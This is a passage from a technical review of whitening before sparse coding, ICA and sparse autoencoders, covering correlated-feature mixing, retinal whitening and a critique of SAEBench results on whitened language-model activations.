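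Whitening uses the measured covariance, so it can be applied without knowing which case holds. In a further test, Xiao and Wilson scored how accurately each autoencoder activated the correct features, and ZCA whitening beat division by the known factors in 34 of 36 runs. They do not identify the reason. The design suggests that whitening undoes any stretch and otherwise changes little, because random directions cover the space fairly evenly and so give the unstretched data nearly equal variances in all directions. If the true directions were concentrated in part of the space, whitening would not restore the original coordinates.

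### Whitened directions when features are correlated

All of these features were independent or close to it. For correlated features, the effect of whitening can be calculated exactly when there are as many features as dimensions. Let the features be centred with variance 1, and let P be their correlation matrix, the average of s sᵀ. The covariance of the measurements is then

C = A P Aᵀ

and the whitened dictionary B = C^(−1/2) A satisfies

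BᵀB = Aᵀ C⁻¹ A = Aᵀ (Aᵀ)⁻¹ P⁻¹ A⁻¹ A = P⁻¹

The inner products between whitened feature directions are therefore the entries of the inverse correlation matrix of the features. The original dictionary A cancels out, so the angles between feature directions after whitening depend only on how the features are correlated.

Dividing each entry of P⁻¹ by the lengths of the two corresponding whitened directions gives the cosine of the angle between them. For features i and j, this cosine is minus their partial correlation, the correlation that remains after removing everything the other features can predict linearly. If all the features are uncorrelated, their partial correlations are zero and the whitened directions are perpendicular, as proved earlier.

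Suppose two features have perpendicular directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a correlation of 0.6, for example because each is active on 10% of inputs and both are active on 6.4%. With only two features, the partial correlation equals the correlation, so whitening moves the directions from 90 degrees apart to about 127 degrees, a cosine of −0.6.

An orthogonal method such as FastICA must therefore get at least one of the two directions wrong. If it splits the error evenly, each estimate is 18 degrees off. Mapped back to the original coordinates, the estimates are (0.949, 0.316) and (0.316, 0.949), so each contains a third as much of the wrong feature as of the right one.

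If these two wrong directions were the true ones and the features were uncorrelated, the measurements would have the same covariance matrix, with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.6.

| True situation | Feature correlation | Cosine before whitening | Cosine after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping directions | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Features that occur together | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

Covariance alone can't distinguish the two situations, and whitening treats both as if they were the first. Telling them apart requires information beyond the covariance, such as the lines that appear in a scatter plot of sparse data.

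Whitening can also make correlated features harder to find for a method that does not require perpendicular directions. Suppose again that two features with perpendicular directions are each active on 10% of inputs, always at strength 1, and that sparse coding chooses the dictionary with the smallest L1 norm. Let r be the fraction of inputs on which only the first feature is active and q the fraction on which both are. Tilting the first dictionary direction slightly towards the second raises the L1 norm of the first group and lowers that of the second by the same amount per input. The true dictionary is therefore stable only if r is greater than q, which means a correlation below 0.44. After whitening, the directions are more than 90 degrees apart, and the same calculation with correlation ρ gives the condition

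r(1 − ρ) > q(1 + ρ)

This holds only for correlations below 0.29. Between 0.29 and 0.44, the true dictionary is a local optimum for the original data but not for the whitened data.

Correlation that many features share does less damage. If every pair of 768 features in a 768-dimensional space has a correlation of 0.1, the partial correlations are only about 0.0013, because the other features together predict nearly all of the shared variation. Whitening then leaves the directions almost perpendicular, and the best perpendicular solution is about two degrees off from each one. The harm comes from specific links between a few features, such as a general concept and one of its special cases.

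### Feature hedging

Sparse autoencoders can also mix correlated features without any whitening. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies autoencoders with fewer hidden units than there are features. Its simplest model has two features with perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions, each with strength 1 when active, and an autoencoder with one hidden unit. Ideally, the unit would represent one feature and ignore the other.

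When the features were independent and active on 25% and 20% of inputs, the unit learned the more common feature exactly. The decoder's bias learned the less common feature's direction, with a length of 0.2, which is that feature's average value.

Chanin and colleagues then made the second feature active on a fifth of the inputs where the first was active, and on no others. The unit's direction now included some of the second feature, and its cosine with that feature was about a quarter of its cosine with the first. They call this mixing "feature hedging".

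Squared error explains the result. Suppose that the unit has a direction w of length 1, that its output is wᵀx, and that the decoder's bias accounts for the mean. The remaining error is then all the variance outside direction w, so the best w is the first principal direction of the data. For independent features, the covariance matrix in the coordinates of the two features is diagonal, and the first principal direction is the more variable feature. For the general feature and its special case, the matrix is

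[[0.1875, 0.0375], [0.0375, 0.0475]]

and its first principal direction is (0.97, 0.24). The second entry is a quarter of the first, as in the experiment. Learning the first feature alone would leave an error of 0.0475, and the mixture leaves 0.0381. A single unit can't reconstruct both features, but it can reduce the average error by guessing that some of the second feature is present whenever the first is.

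A stronger sparsity penalty does not always prevent this mixing. The special case occurs only with the general feature, so adding it to the unit's direction does not make the unit active on more inputs. Chanin and colleagues also computed the loss for a range of mixtures of two such features, and the sparsity penalty did not move the minimum loss away from the mixture.

When the second feature was active on 20% of inputs that contained the first feature and 10% of those that did not, a correlation of only 0.13, the unit mixed the features at an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but not at 0.1. The stronger penalty prevented mixing because a mixed unit is active on more inputs. When the features tended to avoid each other, the unit learned the first feature minus some of the second, and a stronger penalty did not prevent this. With two hidden units instead of one, the autoencoder recovered both features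 in both the positively and negatively correlated cases.

To look for hedging in a language model, Chanin and colleagues added 64 hidden units to trained autoencoders and continued training. If the old units had absorbed parts of missing features, those parts should move to the new units. They measured how far the old directions changed within the space spanned by the new ones, and subtracted the same measurement for random directions. In Gemma-2-2B, the effect was strongest for autoencoders with 4,096 or fewer hidden units and persisted at 65,536. The evidence is indirect because the model's true features are unknown.

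Chanin and colleagues did not test whitening, so its effect on hedging has to be inferred. In the two-feature model, whitening within the plane of the features would give every direction the same variance. Squared error measured in whitened coordinates would then favour neither the mixture nor the true feature, and the outcome would depend on the sparsity penalty. If the error is measured in the original coordinates, as in Sarawatula and Klindt's training procedure, the mixture still has the smallest error, so training still has a reason to produce it. Whitening also can't add the missing hidden units. For the general feature and its special case, which have a correlation of 0.40, it would move two perpendicular directions to about 113 degrees apart.

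Whitening changes the coordinates of the data but not which features occur together. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) tried to break up this co-occurrence by randomly replacing parts of the text with "..." during training. They tested this only on language models, where they could not check the learned directions against the true ones.

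### Too few active units

An autoencoder with enough hidden units can still fail to recover the features if too few units can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used five features with perpendicular directions in 20 dimensions. Each feature was active on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average, and the first was positively correlated with the other four. An autoencoder with five hidden units, averaging two active units per input, recovered all five directions.

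They then lowered the average to 1.8 and started the autoencoder from the correct solution, but training moved it away from that solution. The units for the other four features each acquired some of the first feature, but none of each other's features. When the first feature was negatively correlated with the others, these units acquired a negative amount of it.

A larger model had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and an average of 11 active features. A trained autoencoder limited to an average of five active units reached a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary with the same limit had an error of 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when the limit is below the true number of active features, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected squared error. With 18 active units, more than the true average, some directions were also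 mixtures, but many were correct.

The order of training also mattered. An autoencoder that started with 20 active units and gradually decreased to 11 found the correct features, but one that started with two and increased to 11 did not fully recover.

These failures limit what whitening could achieve. When an autoencoder has too few active units, a wrong dictionary can have a lower error than the true one. If whitening makes the search easier, it may only help the autoencoder reach the wrong dictionary sooner. This too is an inference, because the experiments did not include whitened data.

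Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing the number of active units that minimizes the average absolute cosine between the learned directions. In the 50-feature model, this gave the true number, 11. The method relies on the true directions being nearly perpendicular, but whitening makes the directions of correlated features non-perpendicular. Anyone who trains on whitened activations should therefore map the learned directions back to the original coordinates before computing the cosines.

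### Correlation in a larger benchmark

The toy models have at most 50 features, and most have no superposition. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a much larger model, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 features active at once. Some features are special cases of others, and the model adds random correlations between features. The recommended autoencoder has only 4,096 hidden units, because autoencoders for language models probably also have fewer units than there are features.

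They pair learned directions with true ones and average the absolute cosines to score how well they match. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same kind of score as a standard for checking indirect measures of quality. A second score, F1, measures how well each hidden unit detects its best-matching feature. It combines the fraction of the unit's activations that are correct with the fraction of the feature's occurrences that the unit detects, and its maximum is 1.

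The best autoencoders reached an F1 of about 0.88. They were Matryoshka autoencoders, in which nested groups of hidden units must each reconstruct the input on their own. Linear classifiers trained with the true labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. A linear readout with a threshold can therefore detect most of these features more accurately than the autoencoders do, although it needs labels to find the right weights.

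To isolate the effect of correlation, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the parameter that controls its strength from 0 to 0.25. Reconstruction improved for most types of autoencoder, while F1 fell slightly. This is expected if the autoencoders mix correlated features to reduce reconstruction error. The match between directions showed no clear trend.

The design of the test itself may partly explain the weak effect. In the standard version, where the parameter is 0.1, typical correlations between the variables that determine which features are active are only about 0.05. The formulas also include a cap that keeps the correlation matrix valid. If the matrix had its standard rank of 25 in this test, the cap takes effect when the parameter reaches about 0.125, and typical correlations never exceed about 0.08. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about strong correlations. The model's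 general and special features are strongly dependent, but that dependence was present at every setting of the parameter.

Changing the number of dimensions had a larger effect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied it from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the same features, so fewer dimensions meant more interference. As interference increased, most autoencoders reconstructed the data less well. The exception, a type that uses matching pursuit, explained more of the variance, but its directions matched the true ones less well and its F1 fell.

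## Experiments on natural images and early vision

Whitening became a standard first step in feature learning largely because of experiments on photographs of natural scenes. Unlike in synthetic tests, the feature directions in these experiments are unknown, but the results show how several kinds of learning algorithm perform on strongly correlated measurements.

### The statistics of natural images

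Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness. Suppose two neighbours each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Their sum divided by √2 then has variance 1.9, and their difference divided by √2 has variance 0.1. An edge that runs between the two pixels shows up only in the difference, which has a nineteenth of the sum's variance.

For whole images, researchers describe the same effect in terms of spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles across the picture. Low frequencies are gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies are fine detail. In natural images, amplitude falls with frequency f roughly as 1/f, so variance, or power, falls roughly as 1/f². Over a 32-fold range of frequencies, such as 8 to 256 cycles across a 512-pixel image, the variance of a single wave falls by a factor of 32², or 1,024. With a condition number of 1,024, gradient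 descent on a linear readout needs about 3,500 steps to reduce its error a thousandfold, but only one step on whitened data.

Coarse and fine scales of an image have about the same total variance, because each doubling of frequency quarters the variance of each wave but quadruples the number of different waves in the band. The fine-scale variance is therefore spread over many directions, while the coarse-scale variance lies in only a few.

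These waves are also the principal directions of the data. Bell and Sejnowski (1997) explain in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters* that this follows if image statistics are the same at every position. Whitening an image therefore means multiplying the amplitude at each frequency by f. ZCA whitening does this without shifting the waves, which is why its name includes "zero-phase".

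An edge is a place where waves of many frequencies line up, so the information about edges is in the waves' positions, or phases. The covariance matrix contains only the strength of each frequency. Olshausen and Field (1996) demonstrated this in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* by applying principal component analysis (PCA) to 8-by-8-pixel patches of photographs and of noise with the same amplitudes but random phases. The components looked identical. Neither PCA nor whitening can therefore find edges, but whitening prepares the data for a method that can.

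### A filter that whitens most frequencies

Before training, Olshausen and Field multiplied the amplitude at each frequency by

R(f) = f · exp(−(f/f₀)⁴)

with f₀ = 200 cycles per picture. The factor f cancels the 1/f decline. The exponential is close to 1 at low frequencies and falls steeply near f₀. Relative to a fully whitened image, the filtered amplitude is 94% at 100 cycles, 37% at 200 and 7% at 256, the highest frequency that 512 pixels can represent along a row.

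Olshausen and Field multiplied by f because squared reconstruction error otherwise gives most weight to low frequencies. In unfiltered images, failing to explain 0.1% of the variance of a wave at 8 cycles adds as much error as missing a wave at 256 cycles completely. They included the exponential to remove artefacts of the square pixel grid, which can represent finer detail along its diagonals than along its rows and columns. The exponential also limits the amplification of noise, much like the constant ε in regularised whitening.

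Bell and Sejnowski objected to treating high frequencies as noise. Sharp edges contain many high-frequency waves of low amplitude, and a filter that suppresses those waves also discards information about exactly where the edges are. They instead whitened all frequencies fully, which affected their results.

### Edge filters from sparse coding and ICA

Olshausen and Field trained a sparse-coding model with 192 directions on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. After about 400,000 patch presentations, most directions looked like short edges or stripes. Each occupied a small part of the patch, had a clear orientation and covered a limited range of frequencies. Three different sparsity penalties, including the L1 penalty, gave similar results. PCA, by contrast, produced patterns that extended across the whole patch.

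Training also made the codes sparser. With reconstruction error at 10% of the image variance, their kurtosis was 20, compared with 7 for a random dictionary. The random dictionary's kurtosis was still well above the Gaussian value because sparse coding pushes values towards zero even when the directions are meaningless, so high kurtosis alone is weak evidence that an algorithm has found real features.

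Bell and Sejnowski obtained similar results with infomax, the neural-network form of ICA. They used 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from four photographs of trees, leaves and similar scenes. After ZCA whitening, the method learned 144 filters, each a readout wᵀx whose weights form a small image. Most were localised and oriented. The outputs of the ICA filters had an average excess kurtosis of 10.04, compared with 4.5 for ZCA filters and 3.74 for PCA filters. All three sets of filters decorrelate the pixels, so the higher kurtosis of the ICA outputs comes from the rotation that ICA learns.

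Bell and Sejnowski also repeated the training without whitening. The filters were qualitatively similar, as the theory predicts for a method with no orthogonality constraint, but convergence was much slower. The slowdown is surprising because they used a modified gradient whose convergence speed does not depend on the conditioning of the dictionary. It likely occurred because their initial weights were much farther from a solution on raw images than on whitened ones.

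The preprocessing changed the feature directions, which are distinct from the filters that read them out. On the fully whitened photographs, the directions mapped back to the original pixels were edges that extended across the patch. When Bell and Sejnowski ran the same algorithm on Olshausen's filtered images, they got localised patches of stripes at several scales, much like those from sparse coding. Part of the apparent disagreement between the two methods therefore came from the treatment of high frequencies.

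### Why edge filters are only indirect evidence

Edge filters attracted attention because they resemble the receptive fields of simple cells, neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) that respond to edges at a particular place and angle. A cell's receptive field is the pattern of light that drives it. The resemblance can't establish that the learned filters are correct, because nobody knows the true features of natural images, and simple cells may serve some purpose other than recovering the variables that generated the image.

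The match is also imperfect. On average, Olshausen and Field's receptive fields covered 1.1 octaves (doublings of frequency) and were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, whereas those of simple cells cover about 1.5 octaves and are about twice as long as they are wide. *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* cites work by Ringach that found important differences between ICA components and the receptive fields of simple cells in macaques.

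Very different models can produce similar filters from whitened patches. *Gaussian-binary restricted Boltzmann machines for modeling natural image statistics* describes a probabilistic network with binary hidden units that learns filters close to those of ICA. Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, obtained sharply localised filters from K-means, which assigns each patch to the nearest of a fixed number of cluster centres. K-means does not model a patch as a sum of several features, so finding edge filters does not specifically support the mixing model x = A s.

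There are independent reasons to doubt that model for pixels. Objects in a photograph hide one another instead of adding their brightness, and Klindt and colleagues found no clear additivity in raw pixels in their elephant-and-ball test. It is also unclear how much ICA improves on decorrelation at removing statistical dependence, which is ICA's own goal. *Natural Image Coding in V1* (Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge, 2009) notes that some earlier studies found the dependence left after decorrelation to be insignificant, while others reported that ICA removed over 100% more dependence than decorrelation did.

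Olshausen and Field's tests on artificial images are more direct evidence that sparse coding can recover features. They built images from sparse combinations of single pixels, of gratings, and of overlapping Gabor functions (stripes that fade out towards the edges). The algorithm recovered the components in all three cases, even though the Gabor functions were not orthogonal. This shows that the method works on images that fit its model, but not whether photographs fit it.

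### Does the retina whiten its input?

The biological argument for whitening starts from the limited capacity of the optic nerve. Horace Barlow proposed that the visual system reduces redundancy, so that neurons do not use many spikes to send the same information. Atick and Redlich applied this idea to retinal ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Many of these cells have centre-surround receptive fields, in which light in the centre and light in the surrounding ring have opposite effects. Subtracting the surround from the centre removes much of the brightness that neighbouring points share.

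ZCA whitening gives filters of the same general shape. In Bell and Sejnowski's data, each filter had a centre one pixel wide and a surround of the opposite sign. Atick and Redlich obtained wider centres by assuming that the input contains noise, which a cell can reduce by averaging over neighbouring receptors.

Graham, Chandler and Field (2006), in *Can the theory of "whitening" explain the center-surround properties of retinal ganglion*, argued that the whitening account combines two hypotheses. One is that the retina removes correlations between cells, and the other, response equalisation, is that cells with receptive fields of different sizes should respond equally strongly, on average, to natural scenes. Response equalisation fitted published measurements of the cells' relative sensitivity, but in a simulation neither hypothesis was enough to explain the centre-surround shape of the receptive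 fields. They suggested that a third constraint, keeping neural wiring short, is also necessary.

Recordings from ganglion cells only partly support decorrelation. Pitkow and Meister (2012), in *Decorrelation and efficient coding by retinal ganglion cells*, found that the cells' spike trains were less correlated than the visual input, but that most of this reduction came from nonlinear processing, including a steep response threshold, and little came from the receptive fields. *Do retinal ganglion cells project natural scenes to their principal subspace* (2016) also reports that correlations were lower than in the pixels, but significant correlations remained.

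Later studies found larger departures from the theory. In *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, receptive fields estimated from natural movies achieved 13% of full whitening in one type of primate cell and no significant whitening in the other three. Karamanlis, Khani and colleagues (2024), in *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes*, showed that natural shifts of gaze can make ganglion cells in marmosets and mice respond together, which adds redundancy.

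Some whitening may happen before the retina processes the image. Small movements of the head and eyes change the light that falls on each receptor. According to *A Riemannian Geometry Theory of Three-Dimensional Binocular Visual Perception*, these movements flatten the average amplitude spectrum up to about 10 cycles per degree of visual angle.

Modellers nevertheless often whiten images to imitate the retina, as in *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1*. This may be a reasonable simplification, but it does not show that whitening helps recover features, since Barlow's argument is about sending information efficiently.

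### Which single-layer learners gained

Coates and colleagues compared several learning algorithms with and without ZCA whitening. They trained each on patches from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, and used the learned features to train a linear classifier. Before whitening, they adjusted every patch to the same mean brightness and contrast. In the main comparison, the patches were 6 by 6 pixels and the number of features ranged from 100 to 1,600.

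The algorithms included a sparse autoencoder, a sparse restricted Boltzmann machine (a probabilistic network with binary hidden units), K-means, and Gaussian mixtures (which model the data as overlapping Gaussian clusters). K-means was tested in a hard version, which identifies only the nearest cluster, and a graded version, which gives a positive value to every cluster that is closer than average.

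| Learner | Effect of whitening | Test accuracy with whitening, 1,600 features |
|---|---|---|
| K-means, graded output | Crucial | 77.9% |
| K-means, hard output | Crucial | 68.6% |
| Gaussian mixtures | Crucial | Not reported |
| Sparse autoencoder | Ambiguous | 73.4% |
| Sparse Boltzmann machine | Clear gain with 100 features, none with many | 72.4% |

Coates and colleagues plotted the accuracies with and without whitening but did not report the differences as numbers. They say in their introduction that whitening gives uniformly better performance whatever the algorithm, which is a stronger claim than their results support.

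The two clustering methods need whitening because neither accounts for correlations between pixels. K-means uses Euclidean distance, so high-variance directions count most, and it groups raw patches mainly by their coarse pattern of light and dark. The Gaussian mixtures allowed each pixel its own variance within a cluster but no covariances. An autoencoder learns weights that can compensate for correlations, which may explain why it depended less on whitening.

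The study is now mainly of historical interest. Its autoencoder used a smooth output function and a penalty on average activity, unlike the ReLU and Top-K autoencoders used today. Classification accuracy also doesn't measure how well an autoencoder recovers sparse features.

### Conventional sparse coding and SAILnet

Simulations with SAILnet (Sparse and Independent Local Network), a sparse-coding network of spiking model neurons, show more precisely how the learning rule matters. Unlike conventional sparse coding, SAILnet updates each connection using only information available at that connection, namely its current strength and the recent spikes of the two neurons it joins.

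Researchers trained conventional sparse coding and SAILnet on 300,000 image patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Conventional sparse coding learned edge-like features from both raw and whitened patches, but learned somewhat faster and more accurately from the whitened ones. SAILnet learned edge-like features only from whitened patches. From raw patches, it learned broad, low-frequency patterns at every setting the researchers tried.

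A synthetic version of the experiment measured recovery directly, using sparse combinations of 256 random directions in 256 dimensions. Both methods recovered the directions. The researchers then stretched the data in steps until their variances were as uneven as those of natural images. Conventional sparse coding worked well throughout, while SAILnet's recovery fell to chance.

The cause is visible in the update rules. After each input, conventional sparse coding changes direction aᵢ in proportion to

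ŝᵢ (x − Σ ŝⱼaⱼ)

where the sum covers all the units. The term in brackets is the part of the input that the whole network has failed to explain. A connection in SAILnet has no access to the other units' directions, so its rule is

ŝᵢ (x − ŝᵢaᵢ)

Each SAILnet unit learns as if it alone had to reconstruct the input. The best direction for a lone linear unit is the first principal direction of the data, as in the one-unit autoencoder that Chanin and colleagues studied. In raw images, the leading principal directions are low-frequency patterns. SAILnet's units also inhibit one another, which should push them towards different features, but the network learns this inhibition from correlations in activity, and strong correlations in the input distort the inhibition. Whitening gives all directions equal variance, so no high-variance directions remain to attract every unit.

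A modified SAILnet supports this explanation. It gives each connection access to its neuron's membrane potential, which sums the neuron's inputs, including inhibition from other units. With this signal and suitably changed learning rules, the network learned edge-like features from raw patches and recovered the stretched synthetic directions. Real neurons probably cannot supply the same signal to every connection, because their branches are partly isolated electrically. The retina might therefore whiten images to make learning possible in the cortex, although the simulations show only that the original SAILnet needs whitening, not that every local learning rule does.

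The benefit of whitening thus depends on the learning rule. For conventional sparse coding and ICA without an orthogonality constraint, whitening mainly saves time, whereas K-means and SAILnet can fail to learn useful features without it. Sparse autoencoders partly resemble both groups. Like conventional sparse coding and unlike SAILnet, they learn from the error of the whole reconstruction, yet Xiao and Wilson's autoencoders lost much of their accuracy on stretched data. One possible reason is their weaker one-step encoder. However, their test also had twice as many features as dimensions, while the SAILnet test had equal numbers, so comparing the two experiments does not isolate the encoder's effect.

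## Benchmark tests: whitening language-model activations before training sparse autoencoders

Sarawatula and Klindt tested whether whitening helps sparse autoencoders trained on language models, whose true features are unknown. They trained autoencoders in pairs, one on ordinary activations and one on whitened activations, and scored both with SAEBench, a public set of tests for sparse autoencoders. Whitening made it easier to detect concepts from single hidden units but made reconstruction worse. Its effect on two tests of removing concepts depended on the type of autoencoder.

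### The experiment

The activations came from layer 8 of Pythia-160M, which has 768 dimensions, and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304. Each autoencoder had 16,384 or 65,536 hidden units, 7 to 85 times the number of dimensions, so the proof that whitening makes feature directions perpendicular does not apply. Even if the features were uncorrelated, whitening could at most turn their true directions into a tight frame.

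The ReLU autoencoders used L1 coefficients of 0.012, 0.02 and 0.06, and the Top-K autoencoders kept 80 or 160 active units. Training used 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from the Pile, a large text collection, with the same data in the same order for both members of a pair. The encoder received whitened activations and the L1 penalty applied in whitened coordinates, but the training error was measured between the reconstructions and the original activations.

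The reported number of runs does not match this design. Two models, two widths and three L1 coefficients give 12 ReLU configurations, and two models, two widths and two values of k give 8 Top-K configurations. Training each with and without whitening gives 40 autoencoders. Sarawatula and Klindt report 40 configurations (24 ReLU and 16 Top-K), each trained with and without whitening, which would make 80 autoencoders. Most likely they counted each configuration twice.

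There are even fewer independent observations, because there are only two models and all the pairs for one model share the same activations and whitening matrix. A small p-value therefore shows that an effect was consistent across widths and sparsity levels, but not that it would hold in other models.

### What the scores measure

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, defined eight tests and applied them to more than 200 autoencoders. Sarawatula and Klindt reported five scores from the suite. Two of them measure reconstruction. Explained variance is the fraction of the activations' variance that the autoencoder reproduces. The loss score measures how well the language model predicts the next token when reconstructions replace its activations:

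loss score = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

Here H_orig is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is its loss when reconstructions replace the activations, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace them. A score of 1 means the reconstructions don't increase the loss, and a score of 0 means they are no better than zeros.

Sparse probing measures how well a single hidden unit matches a human-labelled concept, such as the language of a text or the profession in a biography. The test averages each unit's activation over a text and picks the unit whose average differs most between texts with and without the concept. It then trains a classifier on that unit alone. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new texts, averaged over 35 yes-or-no tasks. For comparison, classifiers using a single dimension of Gemma-2-2B's activations at the same layer scored 0.65.

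Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. For example, Karvonen and colleagues trained one to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely partly on gender. The test then sets the 20 units most relevant to gender to zero and measures accuracy on a balanced set of biographies:

SCR score = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_oracle − A_biased)

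A_biased and A_ablated are the biased classifier's accuracies before and after the removal, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained on the profession directly. If these are 60%, 69% and 90%, the score is 0.3, because the removal closed 9 points of the 30-point gap.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses one classifier for each of several classes, such as professions. It removes the 20 units most relevant to one class and measures how much more accuracy that class's classifier loses than the others do on average. If that classifier loses 12 percentage points and the others lose an average of 2, the score is 0.10.

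In both removal tests, Karvonen and colleagues add the autoencoder's original reconstruction error back after removing the units, so poor reconstruction does not directly lower these scores.

### Results

| Score | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | Top-K | Top-K, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss score | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Sparse probing, 1 unit | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
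| SCR, 20 units | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| TPP, 20 units | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

All the changes for the ReLU autoencoders had p-values below 0.0001. For Top-K, the changes in probing and reconstruction were also significant, but those in SCR (p = 0.23) and TPP (p = 0.24) were not.

Sparse probing gave the most consistent result. Whitening raised accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points for both types, which removed more than a fifth of the classification errors.

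The percentage gains on the removal tests overstate the improvement. Sarawatula and Klindt report that whitening raised the TPP score of ReLU autoencoders by 372%, but the score started near zero. Before whitening, removing 20 units lowered the intended classifier's accuracy by only 2 percentage points more than that of the others. After whitening, the difference was 10 points. Whitened ReLU autoencoders still scored lower than Top-K autoencoders trained without whitening on both removal tests, with 0.271 against 0.311 on SCR and 0.098 against 0.141 on TPP.

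Percentage changes also understate the drop in reconstruction quality. For ReLU autoencoders, the loss score falls by only 2.6%, from 0.980 to 0.954, but the damage to the language model's predictions more than doubles, from 0.020 to 0.046 on this scale. For Top-K autoencoders, the damage roughly triples, from 0.010 to 0.032. Unexplained variance rises by 22% for ReLU and 26% for Top-K.

### Why whitening does not give a Top-K autoencoder new abilities

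Sarawatula and Klindt attribute the gains to a smoother optimisation landscape, based on their two-dimensional simulation. The algebra of their training procedure limits what this explanation can account for.

Let W be the whitening matrix and μ the mean activation. A whitened Top-K autoencoder computes

f = TopK(WₑW(x − μ) + bₑ) and x̂ = μ + W⁻¹(W_d f + b_d)

An ordinary autoencoder can do the same computation if its encoder matrix is WₑW, its encoder bias is bₑ − WₑWμ, its decoder matrix is W⁻¹W_d and its decoder bias is μ + W⁻¹b_d. It then produces the same codes and reconstructions. Since W is invertible, the conversion also works in the other direction. Unless training restricts the weights, the two designs can therefore represent the same functions and have the same lowest possible training error.

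Whitening can still change which of these functions training finds. Top-K autoencoders are trained to minimise reconstruction error, but the whitened ones ended with higher error. If whitening had only made the error easier to minimise, the error should have been lower. The better probing scores must come from training reaching a different kind of solution, or from how the test measures the units.

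One likely cause is that the standard design, as Karvonen and colleagues describe it, keeps every decoder column at length 1. If the columns have length 1 in whitened coordinates, a unit's value is the size of its contribution in those coordinates, so the Top-K step keeps the units that contribute most there.

In the earlier worked example, the variances along the two axes were 1.8 and 0.2. Suppose one feature contributes a vector of length 1 along the high-variance axis, another contributes a vector of length 0.5 along the low-variance axis, and the autoencoder can keep only one. In the original coordinates it keeps the first, which leaves a squared error of 0.25. In whitened coordinates the lengths are 0.75 and 1.12, so it keeps the second, which leaves a squared error of 1 when measured in the original coordinates. Whitening thus favours features that are large relative to the usual variation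 in their direction. This could lower reconstruction quality, but it could also make low-variance concepts, such as a profession, more likely to get their own unit.

Noisy directions could lower reconstruction quality in the same way. They get no extra weight in the training error, but they could be as likely as other directions to use up the limited number of active units. The ReLU penalty has a similar bias, since it is three times as large for a contribution of a given length along the example's low-variance axis as along its high-variance axis.

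Whitening also changes how the autoencoder trains. With plain gradient descent, training in whitened coordinates is equivalent to ordinary training with the encoder's updates multiplied by C⁻¹ and the decoder's by C, where C is the covariance matrix. In the example, the encoder's updates are multiplied by 0.56 along the high-variance axis and by 5 along the low-variance axis, and the decoder's by 1.8 and 0.2 respectively. The encoder therefore learns more evenly, but the decoder learns low-variance directions more slowly. Optimisers that adapt the step size for each parameter, such as Adam, would offset much of the decoder's imbalance. How these effects combine depends on the learning rate. Sarawatula and Klindt used 0.00005 for both versions in each pair, a sixth of the SAEBench value, and it is possible that neither version was at its best setting.

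### Differences in sparsity and scale

Another problem with the ReLU comparison is that the same L1 coefficient can produce a different number of active units when the penalty applies in whitened coordinates. Sarawatula and Klindt do not report this number for their ReLU autoencoders, and Karvonen and colleagues found that many SAEBench scores depend strongly on it. For instance, TPP tends to rise with the number of active units, while SCR can be highest at moderate numbers.

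For this reason they recommend training several autoencoders with between 20 and 200 active units and comparing methods across that range. In the Top-K experiments, where the number of active units was the same with and without whitening, SCR and TPP did not improve significantly. Differences in sparsity could therefore explain some or all of the ReLU gains on those two tests, but they cannot explain the gain in probing, which was just as large for Top-K.

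The probing gain may also come from how the test chooses a unit. The test picks the unit with the largest difference in average activation, which depends on the unit's scale. Suppose unit A averages 12 on French texts and 10 on other texts, with a lot of variation within each group, while unit B averages 1.0 and 0.2 with little variation. Unit B is the better detector, but the test picks unit A because its difference is 2 rather than 0.8. If A's direction has ten times the standard deviation of B's, whitening shrinks A's difference to 0.2 on B's scale, below B's 0.8, so the test picks B.

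Some of the improvement could therefore come from choosing better units from a similar set. The other two tests choose units by their estimated effect on a classifier, which should not depend on scale, and they showed no clear gain for Top-K.

To separate these possibilities, researchers could take an ordinary autoencoder, multiply each unit's values by the length of its decoder direction in whitened coordinates, and repeat the probing test without retraining. An accuracy gain of about 5 points would mean the ordinary autoencoder already had equally good units, while no change would mean whitening had altered what the units respond to.

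### Is the covariance estimate good enough?

Sarawatula and Klindt estimated the covariance matrix from 20,480 activations for Pythia-160M and 32,768 for Gemma-2-2B, or about 27 and 14 activations per dimension. With n independent measurements of d dimensions whose true variances are all 1, the eigenvalues of the estimated matrix fall approximately between

(1 − √(d/n))² and (1 + √(d/n))²

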